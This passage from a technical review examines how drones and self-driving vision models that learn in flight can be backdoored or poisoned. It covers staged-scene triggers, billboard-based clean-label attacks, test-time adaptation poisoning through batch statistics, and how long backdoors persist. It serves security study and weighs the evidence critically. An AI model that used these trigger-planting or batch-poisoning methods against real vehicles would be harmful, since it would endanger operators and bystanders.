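Faulty labels can also corrupt a model when the images are untouched. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only a small fraction of the labels. The paper justifies this approach by arguing that an attacker can't poison the images when the model's owner collects them. A staged scene is a counterexample, because the owner's own camera takes the picture. The result still matters for drones, because a labelling rule that makes the same mistake whenever a certain kind of object is in view could have a similar effect.

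### Four attacks on simulated drones

Huang and colleagues needed crashes to test their crash-investigation method, so they poisoned drones on four simulated missions. For each mission, they first flew the drone by hand, collected 600 to 1,000 camera frames and trained a ground-station model on them. The drone then flew by itself, labelling new frames and learning from them. The attacker placed a visual trigger in the simulated surroundings.

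In **obstacle avoidance**, a distance sensor labels the camera frames. The attacker puts the trigger on obstacles below the flight path, so the camera records an obstacle with the trigger while the distance sensor finds a clear path. Both readings are accurate, and the resulting label, "no obstacle", is correct for the drone's path at that moment. But this training example teaches the model to associate the trigger with a clear path, as the attacker intended. When an obstacle with the trigger later stands in the way, the model may classify the path as clear.

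The paper does not explain why a drone with a working distance sensor would fly into that obstacle. A designer might train the camera model because the camera has a longer range than the sensor, or because the sensor is unreliable in some conditions, but a drone that kept checking the sensor might still stop if the model missed the obstacle.

In automatic landing, the model labels new frames itself after it first detects the landing pad. The attacker puts the trigger near genuine pads. The model correctly labels those frames as containing a pad and gradually learns to associate the trigger with pads. It then detects a pad where there is only the trigger.

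In target following and local navigation, the model also labels its own frames, and the attacker combines the trigger with real targets or places. The navigation model classifies its surroundings as road, petrol station or house, so a wrong classification gives the drone the wrong location.

The landing, following and navigation attacks begin as clean-label poisoning, with correct labels on staged scenes. They may not remain clean-label, for the same reason as in the small classifier example. The obstacle attack is harder to classify because its labels are correct about the path but wrong about the object in the picture.

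The table gives the results for the fully updated models. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on images without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

| Mission | Clean accuracy before take-off | Clean accuracy after learning without an attack | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate after poisoning |
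|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | 96.0% | 98.8% | 83.9% | 82% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 61% |
| Local navigation | 98.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% | 56% |
| Target following | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Before poisoning, the attack success rate was between 0 and 6 per cent, so the staged scenes made a large difference. (The paper also gives success rates of 11 to 24 per cent, but those belong to partial copies of the models that the drone sent to the ground for the crash investigation.)

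Target following is the most worrying case because the model's accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal the attack. The navigation model got a quarter of the ordinary images wrong after poisoning. An operator who tested it would notice, but nobody can run that test while the drone is in the air.

Online learning improved the models very little on these missions, even without an attacker. The landing model improved by 2.8 percentage points, and the target-following model had no room to improve. A real change of surroundings would leave more room for improvement, as it did for the nano-drone, so these simulations are better evidence of online learning's risk than of its benefits.

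The paper's 48 crash scenarios are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they combine the same four missions with four versions of the flight firmware and three link speeds. The accuracy figures above come from just one of the firmware versions. Huang and colleagues do not report how many staged frames each attack took, so readers cannot judge whether someone could do it outdoors. All the flights took place in a simulator, where the lighting is predictable. The results do show that a model trained with ordinary pseudo-labelling rules can learn a staged association and then misjudge most of the frames containing the trigger.

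### When the trigger appears and when it disappears

The attack success rates in the table measure how often an attack works when the trigger is present, but in the tank story the drone fails because the enemy has removed the trigger.

If the target-following model had come to depend on the mark, it should have misjudged at least some unmarked targets, but its accuracy on clean images stayed at 100 per cent. The paper's analysis of this case also describes a model that gives the wrong category when the trigger is present, though it lists the error as category 0 to 1 in some places and 1 to 0 in others. It is just possible that the clean test images, which date from before the flight, were too easy to reveal a dependence on the mark, but as it stands, the experiment does not demonstrate the scenario it accompanies.

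Huang and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) as their source for the marked tanks, but that paper studied simple linear classifiers and an attacker who edits the training data directly. It involved no triggers and no physical scene.

A model could still plausibly fail when the trigger is removed, and the small classifier's training may show how. Its weight on the target's shape grew by 0.58 in the clean run but only 0.51 when the trigger was also present. The trigger helped produce the right answer, so the error shrank faster and the weight on the shape grew less.

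*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a much stronger version of this effect in a network with 500 hidden units. The network had to separate two groups of points in a plane, and both coordinates carried useful information. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate them, the network learned that coordinate and ignored the vertical one. An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes a similar experiment with photographs. The researchers trained a network on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then tested it on unaltered pictures. Brightness was such a reliable clue in training that it kept the network from learning the animals' other features.

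This could happen to a drone if its surroundings changed so much that it had to learn a new appearance. Suppose it starts to snow, and the tanks no longer look like those in the original training data. A drone that trained on unmarked tanks in the snow would learn their new appearance. But if every tank carries a mark, the drone can identify tanks by the mark and learn little about how they look in snow. When the enemy removes the marks, the drone still has roughly the skills it took off with, which no longer suit the scene.

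The drone would end up worse than its ground-station model only if the weight on the tank's shape fell. In the small classifier, training on frames of tanks labelled "tank" doesn't lower that weight, and the score for an unmarked target rose from 0.73 to 0.88. Frames of unmarked tanks labelled "not target" could lower it, for instance if the drone also films its own side's tanks and learns not to follow them.

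The trigger would also have to appear in a large share of the target frames. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors through pseudo-labels by putting a trigger on about 0.2 per cent of the training images. Accuracy on targets without the trigger fell by 3 percentage points at most, and in many tests it rose. The model had plenty of unmarked examples to learn the targets from. In the tank drone example, by contrast, every tank the drone films carries the mark.

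Clean accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the landing mission and 24 on the navigation mission. This could mean that those models had started to depend on the trigger, or equally that training had damaged them generally. Testing each model separately on genuine objects without the trigger and on the trigger without the object would distinguish between the two explanations.

### When every label is correct

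Having a person check pseudo-labels may not stop the attack. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) tested a case in which honest people supplied all the labels, and the attack still worked.

The paper tested a simulated self-driving car that classifies traffic lights as red, yellow or green. Its network, trained in one town with 24 lights, was 99.57 per cent accurate there but only 65.51 per cent accurate in a second town with 37 lights. This is domain shift again, and the network was retrained on images from the second town to correct it. The paper calls this online learning, though it is slower than what the nano-drone does, because a person labels the images and training ends before the car goes into service.

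The attacker rents electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights. While the car is collecting its training images, each billboard shows a picture of a dog, a cat or a fish, with a different animal for each colour of the light. The lights work normally, and the labeller correctly records their colours. Once the car is in service, the attacker swaps the pictures so that each appears with the wrong colour.

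Retraining on images without the attack raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25 per cent, even with billboards in the test images. The billboards alone therefore did not confuse the network. With the attack, accuracy fell a long way:

| Lights with billboards during training (of 37) | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at other lights as well | Accuracy with billboards also moved a few metres |
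|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 34% | not applicable | 35% |

Three billboards were enough to make the retrained network misread nearly one light in four. With nine or more, it did worse at the affected lights than the original network had done in the town without any retraining. With billboards at every light, its accuracy was 34 per cent, about the same as guessing among three colours. A network that followed only the pictures on the billboards would have been wrong every time, so this one had not come to rely on them completely.

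The association also carried over to lights where the network had never seen a billboard during training, so avoiding a known bad location may not contain the problem. The attacker didn't need to put the billboards back in exactly the same positions, and other sets of pictures worked about as well.

Many systems retrain only their last layers, so Patel and colleagues tested whether that would limit the damage in the case with 18 poisoned lights.

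| Share of the weights retrained | Accuracy at the poisoned lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| 42% | 65.7% | 69.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Retraining fewer weights helped, but the network still got about one light in four wrong. The nano-drone retrains 2.5 per cent of its weights, far less than the smallest share tested, so the result does not show how well such a small update would resist the attack.

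Human labelling could not prevent the poisoning because the labeller was asked only about the lamp, while the network learned from the whole picture. A lamp 30 metres away covers very few pixels, whereas a billboard next to it covers many and changes at the same moments. An auditor looking for wrong labels would find none. The auditor might well notice the billboards, but would have no reason to suspect the animal pictures unless someone compared those pictures with the lights.

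The swap in the final stage combines the two kinds of failure, because it removes the picture the network had learned to expect and puts a misleading one in its place. Patel and colleagues do not report how the poisoned network performed with the billboards switched off, which would have shown whether it could still read the lamps.

The whole study took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker also has to keep the billboards synchronised with the traffic lights throughout data collection, which takes much more control over a place than putting a mark on a tank.

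### Why a trigger may not take hold

Some experiments with real objects have gone badly for the attacker. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten volunteers with and without everyday accessories and trained networks to recognise their faces. They tried to make the networks mistake one volunteer for another whenever the first wore sunglasses.

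As a baseline, Dao and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the second person wearing the sunglasses. This is the closest equivalent to staging a scene, because the object is real, the label is true and the image is unedited. It never succeeded for four of the five pairs of volunteers, whether the added photographs made up 5 or 10 per cent of the second person's images. For the remaining pair, the success rate was 35 and 81.5 per cent, but the network already made the desired mistake 26 per cent of the time before the photographs were added. The researchers suspect that the second person's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses.

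The more successful method, which makes small calculated changes to the pixels of the training images, reached over 95 per cent for four pairs and 85 per cent or more for the fifth. A sensor-only attacker can't make those changes without access to the image files, so the weak baseline is the better guide to what staging alone would have achieved.

The difference from the drone and traffic-light results probably comes from how much the trigger could improve each network's predictions. A network that can already recognise a face learns little more from the sunglasses in a few photographs, much like the small classifier whose shape weight started at 6. The traffic-light network, however, was wrong a third of the time when retraining began, and the billboards were always a reliable clue at the poisoned lights.

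A self-labelling model must also recognise the target before it can attach the right label to the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that early in training, the model labelled few of the poisoned images as the attacker's chosen class. As the model improved, it labelled more of them correctly, and the backdoor grew stronger after a delay. The attack's success rate eventually passed 80 per cent on most combinations of dataset and learning method.

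The researchers also tried older attacks that put the trigger on objects of other classes and relied on the model to mislabel them. These almost always failed, because the model gave the poisoned images many different labels and formed no clear association. The newer attack was weaker for classes that the model recognised poorly and for some that it recognised very well. The researchers suspect that the model learned the latter so easily that it did not need the trigger. A self-labelling model therefore seems most vulnerable when it can label the target correctly but still has something to learn about it.

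Adding more staged frames does not always help the attacker either. In the same experiments, the attack worked best when the trigger was on roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the training images. Above that range, some of the poisoned images received unrelated labels and the association weakened. These numbers won't transfer directly to a drone, because the researchers added their trigger digitally to small images and trained for up to 200,000 steps, whereas the nano-drone makes 80 weight updates.

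The timing of those frames can matter as much as their number. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a classifier that is used only once training ends, which resembles the nano-drone's plan to learn first and then fly on the result, with one that is used throughout training, as on the drones that Huang and colleagues simulated.

With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the attacks on the final classifier concentrated on the last training examples. Attacks on a classifier in continuous use mostly concentrated on the early examples, because an early error affects every later answer. When the learning rate fell quickly, the early examples were the most valuable to the attacker in both situations. Classifiers trained this way were also the most vulnerable overall, probably because so much depends on a few early examples. The order of the frames should matter less on the nano-drone, which goes through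 its stored examples several times.

These attacks assume an attacker who knows all the training data in advance and can alter chosen examples freely. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) instead studies an attacker who sees each example as it arrives and can change it slightly, without knowing what will come next or how the data is distributed. In the paper's experiments, this attacker's results were still nearly optimal. Someone waiting beside a drone's flight path is in a more similar position to this attacker, but would have to rearrange a physical scene instead of editing the data directly.

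### Later work on vehicles and controllers

Later research has extended parts of *Bait and Switch*, but no published study appears to have repeated the full experiment with a real vehicle. The drone attacks by Huang and colleagues are the closest successor. They also use staged scenes and a model that learns from them, but the labels are automatic instead of human.

Most work on road vehicles uses a physical trigger but assumes the attacker can reach the training data by some means other than staging scenes. Han, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned the training samples of lane-detection software so that it would respond to physical triggers. *Physical Backdoor Attack Can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* extends the idea to driving systems whose models handle both images and text. It shows that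 common objects can cause unsafe actions such as sudden acceleration, but the attack relies on generated training samples, not scenes recorded by the car's cameras. Both papers provide evidence that an ordinary object can trigger a backdoor on the road, but neither tests whether an attacker could plant one just by arranging what a vehicle's sensors record.

Researchers have also studied clean-label poisoning of laser-scanner data. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) considers an attacker who slightly distorts up to 40 per cent of the three-dimensional scans used to train vehicles and leaves the labels alone. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model, which is also realistic for a sensor-only attacker. Unlike a sensor-only attacker, however, this one plants the poisoned samples in public datasets that developers later download.

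In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poison the operational data used to build a vehicle's low-level controller, rather than its perception model. This controller turns a desired movement into steering or motor commands. A particular driving manoeuvre or a patch on the road can then trigger the weakness created by the poisoned data. PX4's standard controllers are less exposed because their gains are fixed, but a drone that tuned its controller from flight data could have the same problem even if its perception model never changed.

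## Poisoning models that adapt without labels

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the simulated drones labelled each frame before training on it. Test-time adaptation often skips this step and adjusts the model to each batch of images without labels. Most methods work through the batch normalisation layers. They recompute the mean and variance that these layers use, change a few weights to make the model's predictions more confident, or do both.

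A frozen model processes each image separately. With either kind of adaptation, a manipulated image can change the model's output for an unaltered one.

### How one frame changes the verdict on others

A network expresses how strongly a visual feature, such as an edge or a texture, is present as a number. A batch normalisation layer rescales the numbers for each feature:

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

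Here x is the original value, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that feature's values. The weights γ and β, which the network learned in training, scale and shift the result. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

A frozen model takes μ and σ² from its training data. In fog the contrast drops, the values shift, and the later layers receive numbers unlike those they trained on. Taking μ and σ² from the current batch instead brings the values back into a familiar range, which can greatly improve accuracy. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports on a network that classified only 19 per cent of low-contrast images correctly when frozen. After 40 batches of adaptation with Tent, a popular method that makes both kinds of adjustment, it classified 84 per cent correctly.

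The weakness shows up in a batch of just ten frames. Suppose the feature is part of a landing-pad marking, and each frame contributes one value. Five frames have a value of 1 and five have a value of 3, so the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Now something in one of the frames raises its value from 3 to 21. The mean becomes 3.8 and the standard deviation 5.8. With γ = 1 and β = 0, and ignoring ε, the layer's outputs are:

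| Original value | Output in the ordinary batch | Output when one 3 has become 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.48 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 21 | not present | +2.96 |

If the next layer treats a positive number as "marking present", it no longer detects the marking in the four frames that still have a 3, even though those frames are as the camera recorded them and the weights have not changed.

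Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prove in *MedBN* that a single value can move a batch's mean arbitrarily far, whatever the size of the batch. Their defence uses the median, which resists this. The proof lets the attacker choose any value, but a real picture has a limited range of brightness, which limits how strongly it can activate a feature.

If the model recomputes μ and σ² for every batch, the damage ends with the batch. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because no lasting part of the model has changed, although here the attacker manipulates one image and the model misjudges another. Other methods keep a running average. DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) updates it after every image:

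μ ← (1 − m) · μ + m · μ(new image)

The variance follows the same rule. The number m starts near 0.1 and shrinks as more images arrive. A manipulated image therefore keeps affecting the model until later images dilute it.

### Updates that make the model more confident

The second kind of adaptation changes γ and β. It needs a measure of the model's uncertainty, which is usually the entropy of its prediction:

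H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to answer j. With two possible answers, H is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 when it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Tent averages H over the batch and takes one step downhill:

γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ  and  β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

This is the ordinary training rule with entropy in place of the usual loss. The correct answer does not appear anywhere in it.

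The two-weight classifier that learned to associate a trigger with a target shows the consequence. If it trained by lowering its entropy, each frame would change the bias, and the weight of every feature present, by

η · z · p · (1 − p)

The score z is positive when the classifier leans towards "target" and negative when it leans the other way. With η = 1, a frame given a 0.73 probability of "target" raises the weights by 0.20, and a frame given 0.27 lowers them by 0.20. Both updates make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. Training on its own pseudo-labels would have the same effect, with slightly larger steps, but would leave labels that someone could check afterwards.

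Unlike recomputed batch statistics, changes to γ and β stay in the model, and their errors can build up. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on CIFAR-100-C, which contains small photographs in 100 categories with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. Without any attack, the frozen model got 46 per cent of the images wrong, while the model that adapted continuously got 60 per cent wrong. On a drone, a drop in accuracy during adaptation would therefore be weak evidence of poisoning.

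### Attacks by an insider

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack on test-time adaptation, the Distribution Invading Attack. It assumes the attacker has nearly full access, knowing the model's current weights and seeing all the other images in the batch. The attacker picks one of those images, chooses a wrong answer for it, and adds malicious images that cause the model to give that answer. The chosen image is not altered.

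On ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 made the model give the chosen wrong answer in 93 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods it used. The same 5 per cent share succeeded in only 23 to 26 per cent of trials on CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images in ten categories with similar corruptions. It took 40 malicious images to pass 80 per cent on that dataset.

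Wu and colleagues designed most of their malicious images to disturb only the batch statistics, ignoring the weight update. The attack still worked on methods that make both adjustments, though somewhat less often than on the method that only recomputes the statistics. Its high success rate is therefore mainly evidence that one image can affect another in the same batch, and is much weaker evidence of lasting damage to the model.

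The attack succeeded in 64 to 84 per cent of trials even when the researchers disguised 20 of the malicious images as ordinary photographs with snow or fog. But a computer had calculated the snow and fog for each picture, and real weather would not reproduce these effects.

Wu and colleagues also tested a version that uses the correct answers to all the other images to raise the error rate on them. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider would see only the model's predictions, not the correct answers. Without those answers, the attack lost most of its effect. Rifat and colleagues, who include researchers from US Army and Air Force laboratories, then built a version that did about as much damage as the original without using the correct answers. It still depends on an insider who supplies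 the current weights. The criticism does not affect the 93 per cent result, because an attacker with one target image only needs to choose the wrong answer for it.

### Attacks from outside

Cong and colleagues studied an attacker who knows which adaptation method the model uses but cannot see its weights, training data or outputs. For three of the four methods they tested, the attacker develops the malicious images on a substitute model.

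Attacking DUA required no substitute, because random noise added to ordinary images was enough. After ten noisy images, a network's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent. (The paper's introduction attributes this result to another method, but the detailed results show that it belongs to DUA.) Accuracy fell this quickly partly because of DUA's running average. With the paper's settings, the ten latest images make up a little over half of the average, and all the original training data makes up the rest.

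Tent was much more robust. On an easier set of images, it took 40 batches of 200 malicious images to reduce accuracy by 13 percentage points in fog and 15 points at low contrast.

The models also recovered once they received ordinary images again. After 500 malicious images followed by 500 ordinary ones, a network using DUA classified 66 per cent of blurred images correctly, compared with only 44 per cent when the malicious images came last. After a short attack of 20 images, 100 ordinary images brought accuracy back to 64 per cent. At the nano-drone's recording rate of four frames a second, 100 images would take 25 seconds, long enough for a landing to fail.

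Su and colleagues argued that the earlier studies had overstated the danger, and set stricter rules for the attacker. The attacker knows the model's starting weights but not its current ones, cannot see anyone else's images, and must mix malicious images into the stream while the model is adapting. Every image sent to the model counts towards the attacker's budget. However, the attacker can compare the model's outputs with those of a private copy and train the copy to match the model as it changes.

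Under these rules, Su and colleagues tested older attacks alongside two new ones. The table gives the error rate on images the attacker did not touch when attacks were spread evenly through the stream. The last four rows show different adaptation methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, strongest attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
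| Frozen model | 44% | unaffected | 82% | unaffected |
| Tent | 20% | 74% | 63% | 78% |
| SAR | 19% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| CoTTA | 16% | 18% | 63% | 69% |
| ROID | 16% | 19% | 53% | 60% |

On CIFAR-10-C, poisoning made Tent worse than no adaptation but hardly affected CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over time. Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work had suggested.

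The comparison with the frozen model is just as important when deciding whether to switch adaptation off. In seven of the eight cases in the table, the adapting model made fewer mistakes under the strongest attack than the frozen model made with no attack. The exception is Tent on CIFAR-10-C. (On CIFAR-100-C, SAR also did worse than the frozen model.) These tests favour adaptation, though, because they used the most severe level of image corruption, at which a frozen model performs very badly. An average error rate also does not show whether an attacker can cause a particular mistake at a critical moment.

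*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes a more selective attack, which makes a model misclassify only images that contain a trigger and keeps its other predictions close to normal. The attacker knows the model's starting weights, but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on average, and between 67 and 97 per cent across the main tests. Without the attacker's other images in the batch, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer less than 4 per cent of the time.

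Earlier targeted attacks made the model give the attacker's chosen answer suspiciously often. This one barely changed how often the model gave each answer, so an operator who watched only for a surge in "landing pad" predictions would probably miss it.

The 90 per cent figure applies when the attacker supplies half of every batch, which is a demanding condition. Average success fell to about 60 per cent when that share varied evenly between 10 and 50 per cent, and to about 38 per cent when it was usually near 10 per cent. The malicious images and the image with the trigger must also be in the same batch. The attack is therefore weaker than an ordinary backdoor, which stays in the model and can be used where the attacker controls only the trigger.

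Domain shift made this attack easier, as it does when a model learns a trigger from labelled frames. In one set of tests with Tent, the attack's success rate rose from 72 per cent on the mildest corruptions to 86 per cent on the most severe.

### When the whole batch comes from one camera

Most of these studies assume an online service that adapts one model to images from many users, some of whom are malicious. A drone doesn't share its model with other users, and every image in a batch comes from its own camera.

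The attack also requires a drone that adapts in this way. That rules out the nano-drone, whose earlier layers stay fixed, and AdaptFly, which does not change the network. MobileNetV2, the network that Huang and colleagues used in their simulations, does contain batch normalisation layers. Standard training software updates the running averages in these layers during training unless an engineer turns this off. An attacker could therefore corrupt the batch statistics as well as the weights of a drone that trains its whole network on labelled frames.

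**The attacker's share of the batch** depends on how much of each frame the object fills, as well as how many frames it appears in. An attacker who uploads an image to a service controls all of it, but most of a drone's frame shows ordinary surroundings, and the layer averages over every position in every frame. An object that appears in eight frames of a 32-frame batch is in 25 per cent of the frames, well above the 5 per cent share that was enough on ImageNet-C. But if it fills a twentieth of the picture in those frames, it accounts for only 1.25 per cent of the values in an early layer. In the ten-frame example, raising one value by 18 moved the mean by 1.8. To move it equally far with 1.25 per cent of the values, the attacker would have to raise each by 144. The object has more influence in later layers, where each value summarises a larger part of the picture.

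**The similarity of successive frames** could help the attacker. The image benchmarks mix different kinds of object in each batch, but 32 successive frames from a drone may all show the same roof. In the ten-frame example, a batch of nine 3s and a single 1 turns each 3 into +0.33 instead of +1. If all ten values are 3, each becomes 0, and the feature seems to vanish because its value is the same in every frame. An attacker might therefore weaken a feature by filling the view with something ordinary, without using an odd-looking pattern. This follows from the formula, but the attack studies did not test it. It could also happen by accident, for example when a drone hovers over a car park. Park and colleagues mention streams of similar images as a known problem for adaptation, and running averages as one way to steady the statistics.

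**The time available** also differs. At four frames a second, a batch of 200 takes 50 seconds to fill, and a drone in flight can't wait that long to decide whether something is an obstacle. It would need small batches or a running average. Small batches alone offer little protection. Park and colleagues found that, with about a fifth of the images malicious, an insider's attack succeeded about 84 per cent of the time whether the batches held 200 images or 16. A running average that changes with every frame would suit a drone better, so the attack on DUA is the most relevant of the four in this respect. However, the noise in that attack covered the entire image, whereas an object on the ground would cover only part of it.

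**Knowledge of the model** is harder to obtain from a drone. A sensor-only attacker can't read the model's answers, whereas the attacker under the stricter rules can. Su and colleagues tested attacks that used only the model's starting weights. On CIFAR-10-C, the best of these raised Tent's error rate to 63 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when the attacker could also read the answers. For SAR the figures were 22 and 27 per cent. Lack of access to the answers would weaken an attack on a drone but might not stop it.

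The greatest difference is how the attacker makes the malicious images. All of these attacks alter image files directly, often by a small calculated amount at every pixel. A camera's image of a real object varies with the object's size in the picture, its rotation, the viewpoint and the light, as *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes for patterns that mislead frozen detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks performed well on digital images but very poorly in physical settings. The same difficulties apply to an object that has to disturb a batch's statistics from many angles, and the attacker cannot adjust it once the drone is overhead.

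### An attack on street scenes

Park and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a vehicle's task, using segmentation, in which the model assigns a category such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. They trained a model on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, and let it adapt to SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The model adapted only by recomputing its batch statistics. Each batch had three images, one of which was malicious.

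The attacker chose a pixel in one of the other images and a wrong category for it. The attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A second version, aimed at the untouched images as a whole, reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 25 to 17 per cent.

This experiment is somewhat closer to a drone's situation than the image benchmarks are. The pictures show traffic, the model has to locate things as well as name them, and a camera could record three frames in under a second. In other respects the experiment is as artificial as the others, because the attacker knows the weights and the whole batch, alters the image file directly and controls a third of the images. The model was also doing poorly before the attack, with an overlap of 25 per cent. Changing one pixel is much easier than hiding a car, which covers thousands of pixels.

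A drone that recomputes its batch statistics in flight would have this weakness, because one image affects another in the same way wherever the images come from. But the published success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack with a staged scene would succeed. A more direct test would be to film the same flight path with and without a staged object, let a detector adapt to each recording, and compare its errors on later frames in which the object is out of view.

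## Whether a planted association lasts and can be triggered in flight

For a poisoned update to be of much use to an attacker, the model must retain the link between trigger and output through later training. The drone's camera must also record the trigger clearly enough for the model to recognise it in flight, despite motion blur and changes in distance, angle and light.

### How further learning erases a backdoor

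Most research on backdoors assumes that a model is not updated after its initial training. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied models that keep training on fresh data as conditions drift. They found that this training gradually erases a backdoor, and does so much faster with a well-chosen learning rate.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani tracked this fading step by step in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024 preprint, published at USENIX Security in 2025). In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another, using methods that limit how much it forgets of the earlier ones. Their model learned five tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The researchers planted three established types of backdoor during the first task, after which a trigger in the corner of a picture made the model classify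 a dog as a cat. As the model learned more tasks, the part of the picture that most influenced its answer shifted from the trigger to the dog's face, and it classified the dog correctly again. In one comparison, the clean-label backdoor, which is the closest of the three to a staged scene, failed at the second task, and the other two failed at the third and fourth.

Those failures were on a single example picture. Averaged over all five tasks, the three attacks still succeeded 73 to 75 per cent of the time under one of the learning methods, even though the backdoors were fading.

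The two-weight classifier from the earlier example shows why a planted association can fade only partly. After three staged frames, its weight on the trigger was 0.51, and the trigger alone scored just over 0.50, enough to count as a target. Suppose the classifier then trains on six correctly labelled frames, alternating between empty frames and frames with only the target's shape, starting with an empty one. The bias falls from −0.49 to −1.01, and the score for the trigger alone drops to 0.38, too low to count as a target. The weight on the trigger is still 0.51, because frames without the trigger never change it.

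If the trigger now appears without a target, the classifier correctly labels the frame "not target", and a single update on that label cuts the trigger's weight to 0.13. An attacker who leaves the trigger visible where there is no target may therefore undo the attack.

In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger also respond to other things, so ordinary frames can directly weaken the association. How fast this happens depends on which weights store the association. Guo and colleagues compared neurons that were important for the first task with neurons picked at random. Over four more tasks, the important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average, and the random neurons' weights by 0.36.

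### The access that a lasting backdoor needs

Guo and colleagues used this difference to build two backdoors that persist. Both need more access than a sensor-only attacker has.

In the **blind** version, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss. The altered code adds triggers to some training pictures, gives them false labels and trains the model to keep the backdoor through every later task. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the data, but it works only if the developer or the drone runs the attacker's code. On a drone, secure boot and attestation can catch this kind of tampering if they cover the learning program.

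In the latent version, the attacker controls the training of only one task and places the backdoor in the weights that matter most for it, since later training tends to change those little. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and learning method, the backdoor succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on average and never less than 82 per cent. The same backdoor placed in randomly chosen neurons failed from the second task onwards. The backdoor therefore lasts because the attacker chooses where in the network to put it, which someone who can only arrange a scene cannot do.

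The latent version also worked with a real object as the trigger. On 200 photographs with a ball in the scene, it succeeded 82 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the learning method. However, the attacker supplied false labels for the training pictures that contained the trigger.

A drone could still acquire a latent backdoor through a supply-chain attack. If its developer builds the ground-station model on weights downloaded from a malicious supplier, the backdoor is present before take-off, and learning in flight may not remove it. The developer can look for it while the drone is still on the ground.

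### Lasting damage without a trigger

An attacker with much less access can still do harm that outlasts the poisoned data. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can alter the training pictures for one task, leaving all the labels correct, but has no access to the model or to any other task's data.

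In one experiment, a model learned five tasks in turn, each with two classes. The researchers blurred every training picture of one class in the third task, so that blur alone separated it from the other class. The attack lowered final accuracy on the two earlier tasks from 62 to 44 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on the two later tasks from 64 to 50 per cent, although their training pictures were untouched. The researchers suspect that the false clue makes it harder for the model to learn useful features afterwards. With a different learning method, accuracy fell on the earlier tasks but not on the later ones.

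Of the studies on durability, this one assumes the weakest attacker, so it is the most relevant to a drone. Something similar could happen by accident, for example if a drone recorded all its landing pads in fog and everything else in sunshine. But the attack lowers accuracy in general and gives the attacker no trigger to use later. It also has to alter nearly all the pictures in the affected classes. In a larger experiment with 100 classes, altering 80 per cent of those pictures did much less damage than altering all of them.

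Storing 2,000 clean examples from other tasks and training the model on them alongside the new ones also limited the loss of accuracy to the poisoned task.

### When the memory itself is poisoned

Retraining on stored examples, known as replay, helps only if those examples are clean. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Tim and Kuniyilh, 2026) argues that a poisoned example among those stored renews the backdoor at every update. It also argues that changing conditions may mask a backdoor without removing it, as happened in the small classifier. The analysis is conceptual and concerns connected devices in general.

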